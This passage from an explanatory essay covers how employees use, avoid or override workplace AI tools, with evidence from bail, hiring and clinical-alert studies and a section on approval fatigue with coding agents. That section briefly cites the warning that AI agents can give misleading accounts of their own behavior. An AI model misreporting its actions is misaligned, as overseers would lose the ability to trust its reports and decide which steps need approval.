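Someone who stops using an AI tool may know from experience, rather than guess, how much it helps. If the claims reviewer expects the tool to take time worth 1 and finds that checking its answers takes time worth 3, she has good reason to go back to working without it. Software engineers told The Information that they spent more time correcting AI-written code than they would have spent writing it themselves, according to *Why Are Employees Pushing Back on Workplace AI?* (Rumage, 2025).

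She may also stop out of algorithm aversion, after seeing a few mistakes by a tool that is still more accurate than she is.

Something similar was measured in Kentucky, where more than half of the rise in releases without bail payments had disappeared within five years. The judges were becoming less inclined to follow the recommendation, but they may still have been considering it. A falling usage count would show that people had stopped consulting the tool, but not whether they had found it useless or had merely seen it fail once.

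### When the unapproved tool is the better deal

Suppose the claims reviewer who avoids her employer's tool has an equally good chatbot on her own phone. Her employer has not approved it and keeps no record of its advice, so nobody can blame her for rejecting a correct answer. She still gains 2 per case and spends time worth 1. If her employer has a 0.2% chance of catching her and she would then lose 300, the risk adds an expected loss of only 0.6. Her gain of 2 exceeds the combined 1.6, so she uses the chatbot.

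Her employer is worse off than if she used no AI at all. It still gains 6 from her fewer errors and loses 1 in time, but she is copying customers' files into an outside system. If each case has a one in a thousand chance of causing a leak that costs 8,000, the expected loss is 8 per case. The employer is then 3 worse off per case, although it would have been 5 better off if she had used the approved tool.

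In Writer's *Generative AI adoption in the enterprise* (2025), 35% of employees said they paid for AI tools themselves because their employer didn't provide the ones they wanted, and 27% paid at least $25 a month. The survey question included this reason, so the result can't show how many employees paid for a different reason, such as privacy. But employees who spend $300 a year of their own money on AI are clearly not averse to it.

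Charles Radclyffe, who founded an AI software company, told ITPro that staff often turn to unapproved tools because the approved ones "aren't very good". Oliver Simonnet, a security researcher at CultureAI, blamed rules that block people from using AI instead of helping them to use it safely. Both work for companies that sell remedies for such problems, but their explanations are consistent with staff weighing what they gain by breaking a rule against the punishment they expect. A stricter ban increases the expected punishment, while a better approved tool, available without a long wait, reduces the gain.

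### Do 30% of workers sabotage AI?

The widely repeated claim that about three in ten employees sabotage their employer's AI strategy comes from surveys that the company Writer ran with the research firm Workplace Intelligence.

| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Employees surveyed | 800 in the US | 1,200 in the US and Europe |
| Employees who did not use AI at work | none | none |
| Admitted "sabotage" | 31% | 29% |
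| Put company information into an unapproved or public AI tool | 27% | 35% |

Both surveys excluded anyone who did not use AI at work, although the claim implies that a large group refuses to use it. The most common acts in the 2025 report were putting company information into an unapproved tool (27%) and using tools the employer did not permit (20%). Only about one in ten employees reported acts such as refusing to use AI tools, refusing training or deliberately producing poor work.

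Most of this "sabotage" therefore seems to have been unapproved use of AI. Such use can still do serious harm, since a leaked customer file is just as damaging when the employee who leaked it likes AI. But an employer that responded by campaigning for staff to use more AI could make the problem worse.

The description of sabotage changed as it spread. Writer's *68% of C-suite Say AI Adoption Has Caused Division at Their Company* (2025), a press release, gave refusing to use AI as its only example of sabotage. TechRepublic then reported that 31% of employees had admitted to refusing to use AI tools or their outputs. In covering the 2026 survey, ITPro wrote that employees uploaded sensitive data to unapproved tools in "extreme cases", although this had been the most common act of sabotage the year before.

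The 2026 figures are also hard to reconcile. Writer's press release lists entering company information into public tools as an example of sabotage, but Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) reports that 35% of employees had done this, more than the 29% who admitted to sabotage. At least 6% of employees had therefore done something on the list without counting as saboteurs. Respondents may have had to accept a description such as "sabotage" to be counted, or the two figures may have come from separate questions. In either case, the total depends heavily on the wording.

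Writer sells AI tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Its 2025 report recommends "better-quality AI tools" and includes boxes promoting Writer's own. The survey answers may still be true, and executives at the same companies may well be right to worry about leaks. The surveys support the claim that employees use unapproved tools more strongly than the claim that they are trying to stop AI from succeeding.

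### When avoiding a tool is the right choice

The claims reviewer avoids a tool that would have prevented errors, but other people who avoid a tool may be the first to notice that it doesn't work. Rumage quotes Bob Hutchins, head of a consultancy, who argues that frontline workers who complain that a tool makes their work worse "may be right". A doctor would have lost very little by ignoring the sepsis model that did little better than chance in an outside evaluation.

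In Pennsylvania, following the tool could have harmed the people it was meant to help. It recommends a background report for low-risk defendants, who often face short sentences, but a report can take 60 days or more. A defendant awaiting sentence in jail would have to stay there until the report arrived. One judge refused to keep someone in jail for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so".

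Auditors from Carnegie Mellon University had also recommended dropping the tool's high-risk category because it was not accurate enough. The commission kept the category but raised the score needed to enter it. The auditors' finding gave judges a reason to remain wary of the label, even if they had no dislike of computers.

Staff can also be wrong about a tool. Every worker in Almog's study was more accurate with the AI's help than without it, yet those who feared for their reputations still rejected answers that would have improved their results. An employer could test whether a tool helps by giving it to a randomly chosen half of its staff, asking them to use it, and comparing the two groups' errors. If the error rate was 3% with the tool and 5% without it, but staff still went back to avoiding it, the employer should look at what staff lose by using it. If both groups had an error rate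 of 5%, and the employer had made sure that the group without the tool wasn't using chatbots on their phones, it should stop asking staff to use the tool.

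## Measuring whether overrides improve decisions

An employer whose staff use an AI tool needs to know whether they improve on its recommendations. The easiest figure to collect is the *override rate*, the share of recommendations that staff reject. If claims reviewers reject only 2%, the tool may be excellent, or the reviewers may be afraid of how their supervisor will react to an override. If they reject 30%, they may be correcting the tool's mistakes or rejecting sound recommendations.

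### Corrected errors and spoiled recommendations

An override helps only if the AI was wrong, and does harm if it was right. An employer therefore needs to know what share of the AI's errors staff correct and what share of its correct recommendations they wrongly override. The net change in accuracy is the number of errors corrected minus the number of correct recommendations wrongly overridden, divided by the total number of cases.

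In an invented example, four teams handle the same 1,000 cases. Each case has two possible answers, such as paying or refusing a claim, and the AI is right in 900 of the cases.

| Team | Overrides | Right overrides | AI errors corrected | Right recommendations spoiled | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 40% | 6.7% | 880 |
| B | 50 | 35 | 35% | 1.7% | 920 |
| C | 50 | 15 | 15% | 3.9% | 880 |
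| D | 10 | 10 | 10% | 0% | 910 |

Team A corrects the most errors, but it also replaces 60 correct recommendations with wrong decisions, so the AI alone would have got 20 more cases right. Teams B and C have the same override rate, but B's overrides increase the number of correct decisions by 20, while C's reduce it by 20.

Suppose a team makes n overrides and r of them are right. Each right override adds a correct decision and each wrong one removes a correct decision, so the total changes by r − (n − r), or 2r − n. If both kinds of error cost the same, the team therefore improves on the AI only when more than half of its overrides are right. If a right override saves the insurer 300 and a wrong one costs it 100, the break-even share falls to 100/400, or 25%, and even team A's overrides save money overall. With more than two possible answers, some overrides replace one wrong answer with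 another and leave the number of correct decisions unchanged.

Team A is better than chance at choosing which cases to override. If it had picked 100 cases at random, only about 10 of its overrides would have been right. Its doubts are too unreliable to act on alone, but they are a good reason to ask for a second opinion.

All of team D's overrides are right, yet it finishes 10 cases behind team B. We would expect this from operators with a very high override threshold, so a perfect success rate can be a sign that staff are afraid to override. The employer can calculate the net change by checking only the overrides, but to discover that team D missed 90 errors, it would also have to check a sample of the recommendations the team accepted.

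Overrides that improve decisions with one AI tool can make them worse with a more accurate one. If the AI's error rate fell to 1% and team B still corrected 35% of its errors and changed 1.7% of its correct recommendations to wrong ones, the team would correct 3 or 4 errors per 1,000 cases and introduce 16 or 17.

Comparing a team with the AI alone also doesn't establish whether the recommendations helped the team, because Team B might have reached 930 without them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows how recommendations can fail to help when people overlook that the AI is using the same evidence they are, as the radiologists in the study by Moehring and others did. To find out, an employer would need some staff to decide similar cases without the AI.

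### Hiring managers, merchants and judges

The best field studies of override quality concern tools much simpler than current AI systems. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired people for routine service work similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. Applicants answered an online questionnaire, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire anyone. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant went unhired. On average, the 445 managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made.

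Half of the workers in these jobs left within 99 days, so the firms cared about how long people stayed. Introducing the test lengthened stays by about a quarter. But managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation (roughly 10 percentage points) higher hired people whose stays were 6–7% shorter, even compared with other managers at the same location. Hoffman and colleagues found no sign that these workers made up for their shorter stays by producing more per hour, although only six firms supplied data on output.

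The researchers could not see job offers, so a manager whose green applicants had all turned her down would look as if she had ignored the test. The result held when they looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, where this was less likely.

Overrides that reduce profit on average can still be worth allowing for some products. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, report an experiment at a car parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but raised it for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones. This would make sense if the tool relied on past sales data, since newer products have less of it.

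The bail study by Angelova and colleagues, in which 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large American city between October 2016 and March 2020. The algorithm was a points system, like Kentucky's. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of those to detain one, or 18% of all its recommendations.

Some judges may have overridden the algorithm because they wanted to be stricter or more lenient, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the researchers estimated the outcomes if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. On average, the defendants whom judges released were 2.4 percentage points more likely to miss court or be arrested again than those the algorithm would have released. Nearly 70% of judges made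 overrides that were no better than random.

The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the other judges did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so their override rates would not have identified them. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

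*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, treats the finding about the better judges as suggestive because the sample is small. The estimates for individual judges are also too imprecise to show reliably who is good at overriding, although the judges averaged about 600 cases each. An employer should be even more careful when judging an operator on only ten overrides. If six were right, she may have been lucky, since someone tossing a coin would get at least six right more than a third of the time.

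### The outcome nobody sees

A judge who jails a defendant never learns how the defendant would have behaved on release, and a hiring manager never learns how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. Both face the *selective labels problem*, in which a decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe, so data are missing for the choice not taken.

Assumptions about the missing outcomes can completely change the conclusion. If Angelova and colleagues had assumed that either none or all of the detained defendants would have offended or missed court, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

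They narrowed this range by using the fact that judges worked in shifts, which made the choice of judge close to random among people arrested at the same time and place. Each judge therefore saw a similar mix of defendants, and the more lenient judges' decisions revealed outcomes that stricter judges had prevented.

Suppose that, among defendants with low scores, judges who release 80% see 12% of those released offend or miss court, and judges who release 90% see 14%. If the trend continues, releasing everyone in the group would raise the figure to 16%, which is the estimate for an algorithm that releases them all. The researchers repeated this calculation for many score cutoffs. The method assumes that the trend continues, which is a safer assumption when some judges already release nearly everyone in the group. It also requires a measurable goal, such as avoiding missed court dates and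 new arrests.

Operators' overrides are easier to compare if the employer assigns cases at random. If the best operators get the hardest cases, their overrides may look worse than those of colleagues with easier cases.

Hoffman and colleagues compared the exceptions with applicants whom a manager passed over but the firm hired in a later month. Passed-over green applicants stayed about 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired before them, a difference that could be due to chance. Compared with red applicants hired as exceptions, passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. This is only a partial solution because the firms never hired most of the rejected applicants, and those still available later may not be typical.

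### Asking a second person

An employer can check whether a decision was right by giving the case file to a second reviewer, if the file contains enough evidence to establish the right answer. In a blind review, she sees neither the AI's recommendation nor the first operator's decision, so she has no reason to defend a colleague or agree with the machine. The sample of cases should include accepted recommendations as well as overrides. Blind review works for a disputed insurance claim with a plumber's report, but not for bail, because no file can show what a detained defendant would have done if released.

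Hospitals have used second reviewers to grade doctors' responses to automatic warnings about prescriptions. These reviews are usually only partly blind. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, for example, the reviewers who graded 300 overrides knew that some came from doctors who often overrode warnings, but didn't know how often any particular doctor did.

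*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of the warnings doctors see when entering orders. Comparing two of the studies shows that a higher override rate can go with better decisions about when to override. In one, doctors overrode 93% of warnings about doses, and graders considered 89% of these overrides appropriate. In the other, doctors overrode 78% of warnings about patients with kidney problems, but only 29% of the overrides were appropriate.

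*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) graded 382 alerts from a Seoul emergency department between August 2019 and June 2020. The alert system followed fixed rules and took little account of the individual patient.

| Alert | Doctor rightly changed the prescription | Doctor rightly kept it | Doctor responded wrongly | Graders could not decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
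| Relevant to the patient (28) | 13 | – | 15 | 0 |
| Irrelevant (354) | – | 340 | 8 | 6 |

The doctors rejected 96% of the irrelevant alerts but also 54% of the relevant ones. If they had ignored every alert, they would have been right in 354 cases. They were actually right in 353, or in 359 if all six undecided responses were right. The alerts therefore produced a net gain of at most five correct decisions, and possibly none.

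These proportions don't describe the whole hospital, because Park and colleagues chose alerts that doctors often overrode. The graders also agreed only modestly about whether a response was appropriate. Their agreement was 0.28 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. When reviewers disagree this much, an employer should be slow to use their grades in anyone's appraisal.

A second person can also settle disagreements before anyone acts on them. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared two procedures on ten datasets. In the first, people saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. In the second, a person and the AI judged each case separately, and another person decided when they disagreed. The second procedure was more accurate. People who saw the advice tended to keep their first answer whether the AI was right or wrong, while the independent tiebreakers tended to side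 with the AI when it was right. The tiebreakers were no better at rejecting its mistakes, so the second procedure works best when the AI is usually right.

### Results with newer systems

More recent experiments with AI assistants have had more favourable results. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for checking the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can make against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers working alone did worse than the assistant on every requirement, but with its help they did better than it did alone on most of them. They caught most of its wrong recommendations but relied on some.

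In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people and AI systems answered 81.7% of questions correctly. People alone answered slightly more than a third correctly, and always using the best AI on the team for each question would have given about three quarters. Only 7.7% of the teams' final answers differed from both available AI answers. The override rate was low even though the decisions were good, because people contributed mainly by choosing between the AIs.

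*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) separates questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. On 122 questions where the AI had low confidence, one form of assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance, so there was no sign that the assistance led people into the AI's mistakes.

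When an AI system works through a case in several steps, the reviewer also has to consider what it does after she rejects something. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) compared rejecting a clinical AI's error with giving it a structured correction. Among 84 confirmed errors, the structured correction raised the share resolved by 54 percentage points, but it also raised by 11 points the share of cases in which a new, potentially harmful problem followed. An employer that measured only whether the original error was resolved would overstate the benefit of the override.

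### Signs of bad incentives in the logs

Grading decisions takes time, but an employer can search its logs for signs that staff are responding to blame or paperwork. These signs aren't proof, and each needs a different check.

Operators may give the same reason for many different overrides. Poly and colleagues found that doctors' most common reasons included "will monitor" and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Either may be true, and the first can be checked against later test orders. If doctors entered "will monitor" 100 times and ordered a follow-up test in 90 of those cases, the phrase describes what they did, but if they ordered only ten tests, it is probably a stock phrase.

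Operators may also accept recommendations faster than they could have read the file. A thousand-word file usually takes about four minutes to read, so an operator who accepts after 20 seconds has read very little of it. She may already know the case, or know which paragraph matters. Her employer can check whether she takes longer when the AI is wrong. If she accepts both right and wrong recommendations after 20 seconds, she probably isn't checking them.

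Overrides may drop suddenly after a colleague is disciplined for one. Suppose team B used to make 50 overrides a month, 35 of them right, and now makes 10, all of them right. The success rate of its overrides has risen from 70% to 100%, but the team makes 10 fewer right decisions per 1,000 cases. The employer should check whether the AI or the mix of cases changed at the same time, and whether overrides also fell at an office where nobody had heard about the discipline.

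According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), the less accurate bail judges became stricter after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. Their release rate for other defendants fell by as much as 12 percentage points, although the earlier case gave them almost no information about those defendants. The more accurate judges showed no such pattern.

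Elections had a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. The extra agreement hardly changed the rate of missed court dates and new arrests, which the algorithm was supposed to reduce.

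Logs can also record overridden alerts as followed. The Seoul hospital's log classed 182 of the 382 graded alerts as followed because the doctor had withdrawn the prescription. But Park and colleagues read the patients' records and found that in at least 155 of these cases, the doctor had ordered the same drug again within 48 hours.

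## Making the compliant action the easiest one

The Seoul doctors who withdrew a prescription and soon ordered the same drug again may have found that withdrawing it was the quickest way to clear the alert. People under pressure tend to choose whatever takes the least effort and carries the least personal risk. An employer that wants staff to check an AI system's recommendations and reject the bad ones should therefore make both as easy as it can. If it has to add effort, it should add it to the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm.

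### Cutting the form and the blame

The claims reviewer who suspects that the AI has misread a plumber's report loses 20 by following a wrong recommendation (F) and 60 by overriding a right one (O). Filling in the override form takes effort worth 8 (k). The insurer can shorten the form, promise not to punish a reasonable override that turns out to be wrong, or do both.

| Change | F | O | k | Override threshold |
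|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 60 | 8 | 0.85 |
| Shorter form | 20 | 60 | 2 | 0.775 |
| Less blame for a reasonable override | 20 | 20 | 8 | 0.70 |
| Both | 20 | 20 | 2 | 0.55 |

Shortening the form lowers the threshold by 0.075, and reducing the blame lowers it by twice as much, 0.15. Together, the two changes close most of the gap to the insurer's own threshold of 0.51.

Shortening the form and reducing the blame together lower the threshold by 0.30, more than the sum of their separate effects. Each unit of effort on the form adds 1/(F + O) to the threshold. Reducing the blame cuts F + O from 80 to 40, so shortening the form then has twice the effect. If an employer shortens a form and sees little change, paperwork may still matter, because fear of blame may be masking its effect.

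A rule that protects reviewers who give a reason for overriding the AI can also protect careless or prejudiced reviewers, since they can write down a reason too. The supervisor therefore has to judge whether the case file supports the reason, preferably before knowing how the case turned out. To a supervisor who already knows the outcome, almost any override that ended badly will look unreasonable, and reviewers will have little reason to rely on the protection.

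A shorter form and less blame don't do enough for a reviewer whose wrong acceptances seldom surface. Her F is only 5, so even with both changes her threshold is 0.88. To bring it down to 0.55, the insurer has to find more of the recommendations she wrongly accepted. Suppose she loses 80 whenever one comes to light, and one in 16 does. If a supervisor also reviewed a random fifth of her cases and spotted every mistake in them, one in four would come to light, and her F would rise to 20.

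Checking a fifth of 120 cases a day means checking 24 files, which takes the supervisor more than an hour and a half at four minutes each. If the supervisor checked only 5%, the reviewer would have to lose about 183 for each discovered mistake, instead of 80, to have the same incentive. Few employers could penalize an honest error that heavily without scaring good staff away. A smaller sample may still be worthwhile if the insurer concentrates it on the claims where a mistake would do the most damage.

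### Equal effort for accepting and overriding

The insurer can also change the effort of accepting. If accepting takes effort a, overriding is cheaper when qF + a > (1 − q)O + k, so the threshold becomes

(O + k − a) / (F + O).

Only the difference between k and a affects the choice, so equal effort on both actions cancels out.

Making acceptance and overriding take equal effort can't easily make up for unequal blame. With O still at 60, the insurer would have to make acceptance take 19.2 units more effort than overriding to reach its threshold of 0.51. That is more than twice the effort of the original form, and the reviewer would have to make it every time she accepted a recommendation.

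Full notes on every case would take up much of the working day, so the insurer should ask for something shorter. The reviewer could click on the line of the plumber's report that decided the case. This takes a few seconds whether she pays the claim or refuses it, and the next reader can see what she based the decision on.

If overriding an AI tool takes the same effort as accepting its output, staff may override too readily. The managers who made the most exceptions to a hiring test chose workers who left sooner, and most of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm did worse than the algorithm would have. An employer with staff like these may want overriding to take slightly more effort than accepting. It first needs evidence about the quality of their overrides, because the extra effort would also discourage a team whose overrides are usually right.

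These choices come from the formula rather than from trials, and they work only as well as the formula describes people's behavior. Researchers have tested other ways of adding effort in trials, mostly with doctors and fixed medical rules rather than AI.

### How much procedure staff will tolerate

The override form is rarely the only procedure an employee has to follow. Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008), in *The Compliance Budget*, interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. Their decisions depended on what they expected to gain or lose personally by complying. Beautement and colleagues conclude that people will put only a limited total effort into procedures, called the *compliance budget*, and that they comply less once they reach that limit.

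The effort of complying builds up across tasks, according to the slides *Designing for the Human Element in Security*. The slides treat perceived effort as more important than the effort an employer could measure, and they include delay and the trouble of restarting an interrupted task as part of that effort. A prompt that takes 30 seconds to answer may therefore feel much longer to someone halfway through a difficult claim.

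Suppose the claims reviewer will put up with 30 minutes of procedure a day. She spends 10 minutes logging in to various systems, 10 on override forms and 10 on notes about randomly chosen cases. If the insurer adds a 10-minute checklist on responsible AI use, she will choose what to drop to make room for it. Her manager can see a missing checklist but not an override she never made, so she will probably complete the checklist and save time on override forms by accepting a few recommendations she doubts.

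The insurer should therefore remove a step before it adds one. Removing a requirement can do little harm if staff were meeting it only in form. For example, when the Chinese medical-device company halved its usage target, most of the queries that stopped were repeated or unrelated to work.

Seventeen interviews are too few to establish how large the budget is, or whether people have a definite limit. They may just become less willing with each extra step. The advice would be much the same either way, but an employer couldn't calculate in advance how many steps its staff will accept. A later analysis of interviews with 126 employees, *Comply or die is dead*, also points to conflict with productive work as a reason staff break security rules. Both studies concern security, where the rule usually interrupts the job. Staff may be more patient with checking an AI's recommendation, because that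 can be the job itself.

### Asking doctors to justify an antibiotic

Requiring a short written reason can change decisions while the requirement lasts. Meeker, Linder and colleagues tested this in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (2016), which looked at prescriptions for illnesses such as influenza and acute bronchitis, for which guidelines advised against antibiotics.

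The 18-month trial involved 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, according to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*. Each practice received none, one or more of three measures: software that prompted clinicians to write a justification for each antibiotic, software that suggested other treatments, and monthly emails comparing each clinician's rate of inappropriate prescribing with that of the clinicians who had the lowest rates. All the clinicians received education about the guidelines.

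Inappropriate prescribing fell in every group, but only clinicians who had to give a reason or who received the comparisons showed a significantly larger drop than the control group. The researchers then removed all three measures and followed the clinicians for another year.

| Measure | Inappropriate prescribing when the measures ended | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% |
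| Written justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Comparison with peers | 4.8% | 6.3% |

The difference between the justification group and the control group shrank from 8.1 percentage points to 1.6, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the change came from clinicians going back to prescribing antibiotics, and the rest from further improvement in the control group. We would expect this if the prompt had made prescribing more effortful or embarrassing without changing clinicians' beliefs about antibiotics. An employer that relies on such a prompt probably has to keep it in place, which will continue to use up part of the compliance budget.

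Only the peer comparison group was still doing significantly better than the control group. The researchers suggest that clinicians soon noticed when the prompts disappeared, whereas the comparisons may have led them to see careful prescribing as part of who they were as professionals. CIDRAP also quotes Debra Goff, a specialist not involved in the study, who attributes the result to doctors' competitiveness and their dislike of being a "low performer".

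Other trials are less encouraging. In a smaller pilot trial, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, the prescribing rate for illnesses that don't call for antibiotics fell from 24.7% to 5.2%, but none of the same three measures had a significant effect. All the clinicians had completed an educational module, and the overall fall in the rate left little room for a prompt to reduce it further. Peer comparison improved prescribing in four of the seven trials in *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, though one of the four combined it with another measure.

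A doctor could avoid a justification prompt by recording a different diagnosis. If many doctors in the pilot had done this, antibiotic use for other respiratory diagnoses should have risen, but it fell from 40.2% to 25.3%. The fall is some evidence that the practice was not widespread, although better prescribing for other patients with those diagnoses could have hidden it.

In the antibiotic trial, clinicians had to justify acting against the guidelines. An insurer that requires a reason for every override treats the AI's recommendations as if they were as reliable as those guidelines. The trial does not support treating them that way when the AI is often wrong.

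The insurer could instead ask for a reason whenever a reviewer refuses a claim, whether or not the AI recommended refusal. A family whose claim is wrongly refused may never appeal, whereas a wrong payment costs the insurer a known amount. The extra effort would then protect the people a mistake hurts most. Reviewers would also pay some bad claims to avoid writing a note, so the insurer would have to keep the note short and check a sample of payments.

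### Blocking an action altogether

Clinicians override between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, according to an earlier review that *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* cites. A hospital can respond with a *hard stop*, which prevents the clinician from going ahead until she takes a further step, such as phoning the pharmacy. A hard stop makes k in the formula much larger.

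*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial of a near-complete block on prescribing warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, together with an antibiotic called TMP/Sulfa. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. At two hospitals in the University of Pennsylvania's health system, the researchers randomly assigned almost 2,000 clinicians either to the block or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned to warn them.

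A clinician who triggered the block saw a message that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. She could get past the block by calling the pharmacy or by entering one specific reason on the screen, that the antibiotic was to prevent a type of pneumonia.

Clinicians set off 194 alerts. After 57% of them, they did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, which was the response the researchers wanted. In the control group, software recorded 148 orders that would have set off an alert, and clinicians did not reorder after 13.5% of them. The share who reordered was therefore half as high with the alert, at 43% compared with 86.5%. Strom and Schinnar wrote that clinicians facing the block were "88% less likely" to reorder, which exaggerates the difference because 88% is the adjusted fall in the odds, not in the probability.

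The block also delayed treatment that patients needed. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient who should have received it as a precaution did not. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three days. Before the trial, the university's ethics board had been so sure the block would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical. After these four cases, the board ended the trial early to protect the patients whose clinicians had the block.

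The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. But the alerts involved only 52 patients, and about one in 13 had a delay. To do more good than harm, the block would have to spare the other 12, on average, more than about a twelfth of any harm done by one delay. The trial doesn't show whether it did, because the researchers had not reviewed how many patients who took both drugs went on to bleed.

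Their measure of success had the same gap, because it would count a clinician who gave up on a drug her patient urgently needed as having responded well. An employer that judges a hard stop by how many actions it prevents will therefore miss the harm the stop does.

The effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily declined, although the two groups still differed at the end. Clinicians gave the pneumonia reason for only seven alerts, so they don't seem to have adopted it as a convenient excuse. They may have become used to the message, much as Kentucky's judges gradually returned to their old bail decisions.

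The trial supports blocking an action only if it is nearly always wrong and can safely wait. Overriding an AI recommendation that is wrong one time in ten is a poor candidate for a block. If a hospital blocked its doctors from overriding such recommendations, it would delay treatment for the patients whose doctors had noticed a mistake.

### Choosing what happens when nobody does anything

A *default* is the option that takes effect unless someone changes it. After North Carolina limited opioid prescriptions by law, some hospitals set their software to fill in a supply of three, five or seven days, according to *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*. Doctors could change the number, but they had nothing to type if they agreed with it.

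A doctor can change the default number in a few seconds, so it is unlikely to stop one who has a clear reason to depart from it. It should have more influence on someone who has no strong view or hasn't read the file. The North Carolina study relied on interviews with administrators and prescribers, so it can't measure how much the defaults changed prescribing.

A hospital can go further and remove an option from the ordering screen. *Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* reviewed studies of this change, in which doctors ordered fewer laboratory tests and hospitals spent less. These results are stronger evidence that extra effort changes behavior than that it improves care, because doctors might have needed some of the tests they didn't order.

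An AI recommendation becomes a default when the software fills it in before the operator has decided. If "refuse" is already selected on a claims reviewer's screen, she can refuse a claim without reading anything. Her insurer could leave the field empty so that she has to choose. If it must preselect something, it should be the option that is easiest to undo. The insurer can put a claim on hold today and pay it next week, but a wrongly refused customer may never come back. A hold still harms a family with a flooded kitchen, so this works only if somebody clears the queue quickly.

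### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

People are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its answer before forming their own, according to earlier research reviewed in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026). Requiring operators to enter their own judgment first may prevent this. It also makes accepting the AI's answer somewhat less easy, because an operator who has already entered "pay" has to change her answer to follow a recommendation to refuse.

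The evidence on asking people to make a judgment before they see the AI's answer is mixed. The chest X-ray experiment gives some reason to expect a benefit, but people in *Beyond AI advice* tended to keep their first answers even when the AI was right. The requirement could therefore lead staff to agree with the AI too little instead of too much.

A first judgment also takes time on every case, including those where nobody would have disagreed. At one minute each, 120 cases a day take two hours. The employer could require a first judgment only when a mistake would be serious and hard to reverse. It should also check that people aren't entering the first thing that comes to mind.

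### Asking permission too often

AI coding agents carry out several steps of a task on their own, but many stop along the way to ask for the user's approval. Mitchell and colleagues describe how users who repeatedly approve these requests stop paying close attention to them, a problem known as "approval fatigue". The user wants the work to continue, and approving is the quickest way to continue it.

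Suppose a programmer receives 200 requests a day and needs a minute to check each one properly. Checking them all would take more than three hours, so she will probably approve most of them at a glance. If only 10 would delete files, spend money or make private data public, she could check those in ten minutes and let the others go ahead automatically.

But somebody has to sort the requests, and any mistake removes a check. Several harmless-looking steps can also add up to a harmful one. Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents can give misleading accounts of their own behavior, so the sorting should depend on what an action would do, not on how the agent describes it. Someone can later review the logs of the steps that go ahead automatically. Gaube and colleagues distinguish this kind of oversight, which looks for patterns across many outputs, from intervening in a single case before it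 does harm. Irreversible actions, such as deleting a file, need approval in advance because later review can't undo them.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose rotating people between tasks and training them to recognise fatigue. Their position paper bases its case for these measures on earlier automation research and does not test them on people who supervise agents.

### Making the approved tool easier to use

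An employee may avoid all these procedures by using a chatbot her employer hasn't approved. The claims reviewer was 0.4 per case better off using the chatbot on her phone than working without AI, but 0.5 worse off using the approved tool, because its record exposed her to extra blame.

Making the approved tool twice as fast would only let her break even, so she would still prefer her phone. Removing the extra blame would leave her 1 better off, so she would switch. Faster access helps most when delay drives people away, for example when they wait weeks for an account.

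Somebody may be using those weeks to check whether the tool leaks customers' files. The insurer can do that check once for the whole company instead of once per employee. The blame is harder to remove because the insurer needs the record to find the tool's mistakes. It would do better to keep the record and promise not to use it for discipline. That promise doesn't bind a court, so it would reassure a doctor facing a malpractice suit much less than a claims reviewer worried about her supervisor.

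### When easy compliance becomes thoughtless acceptance

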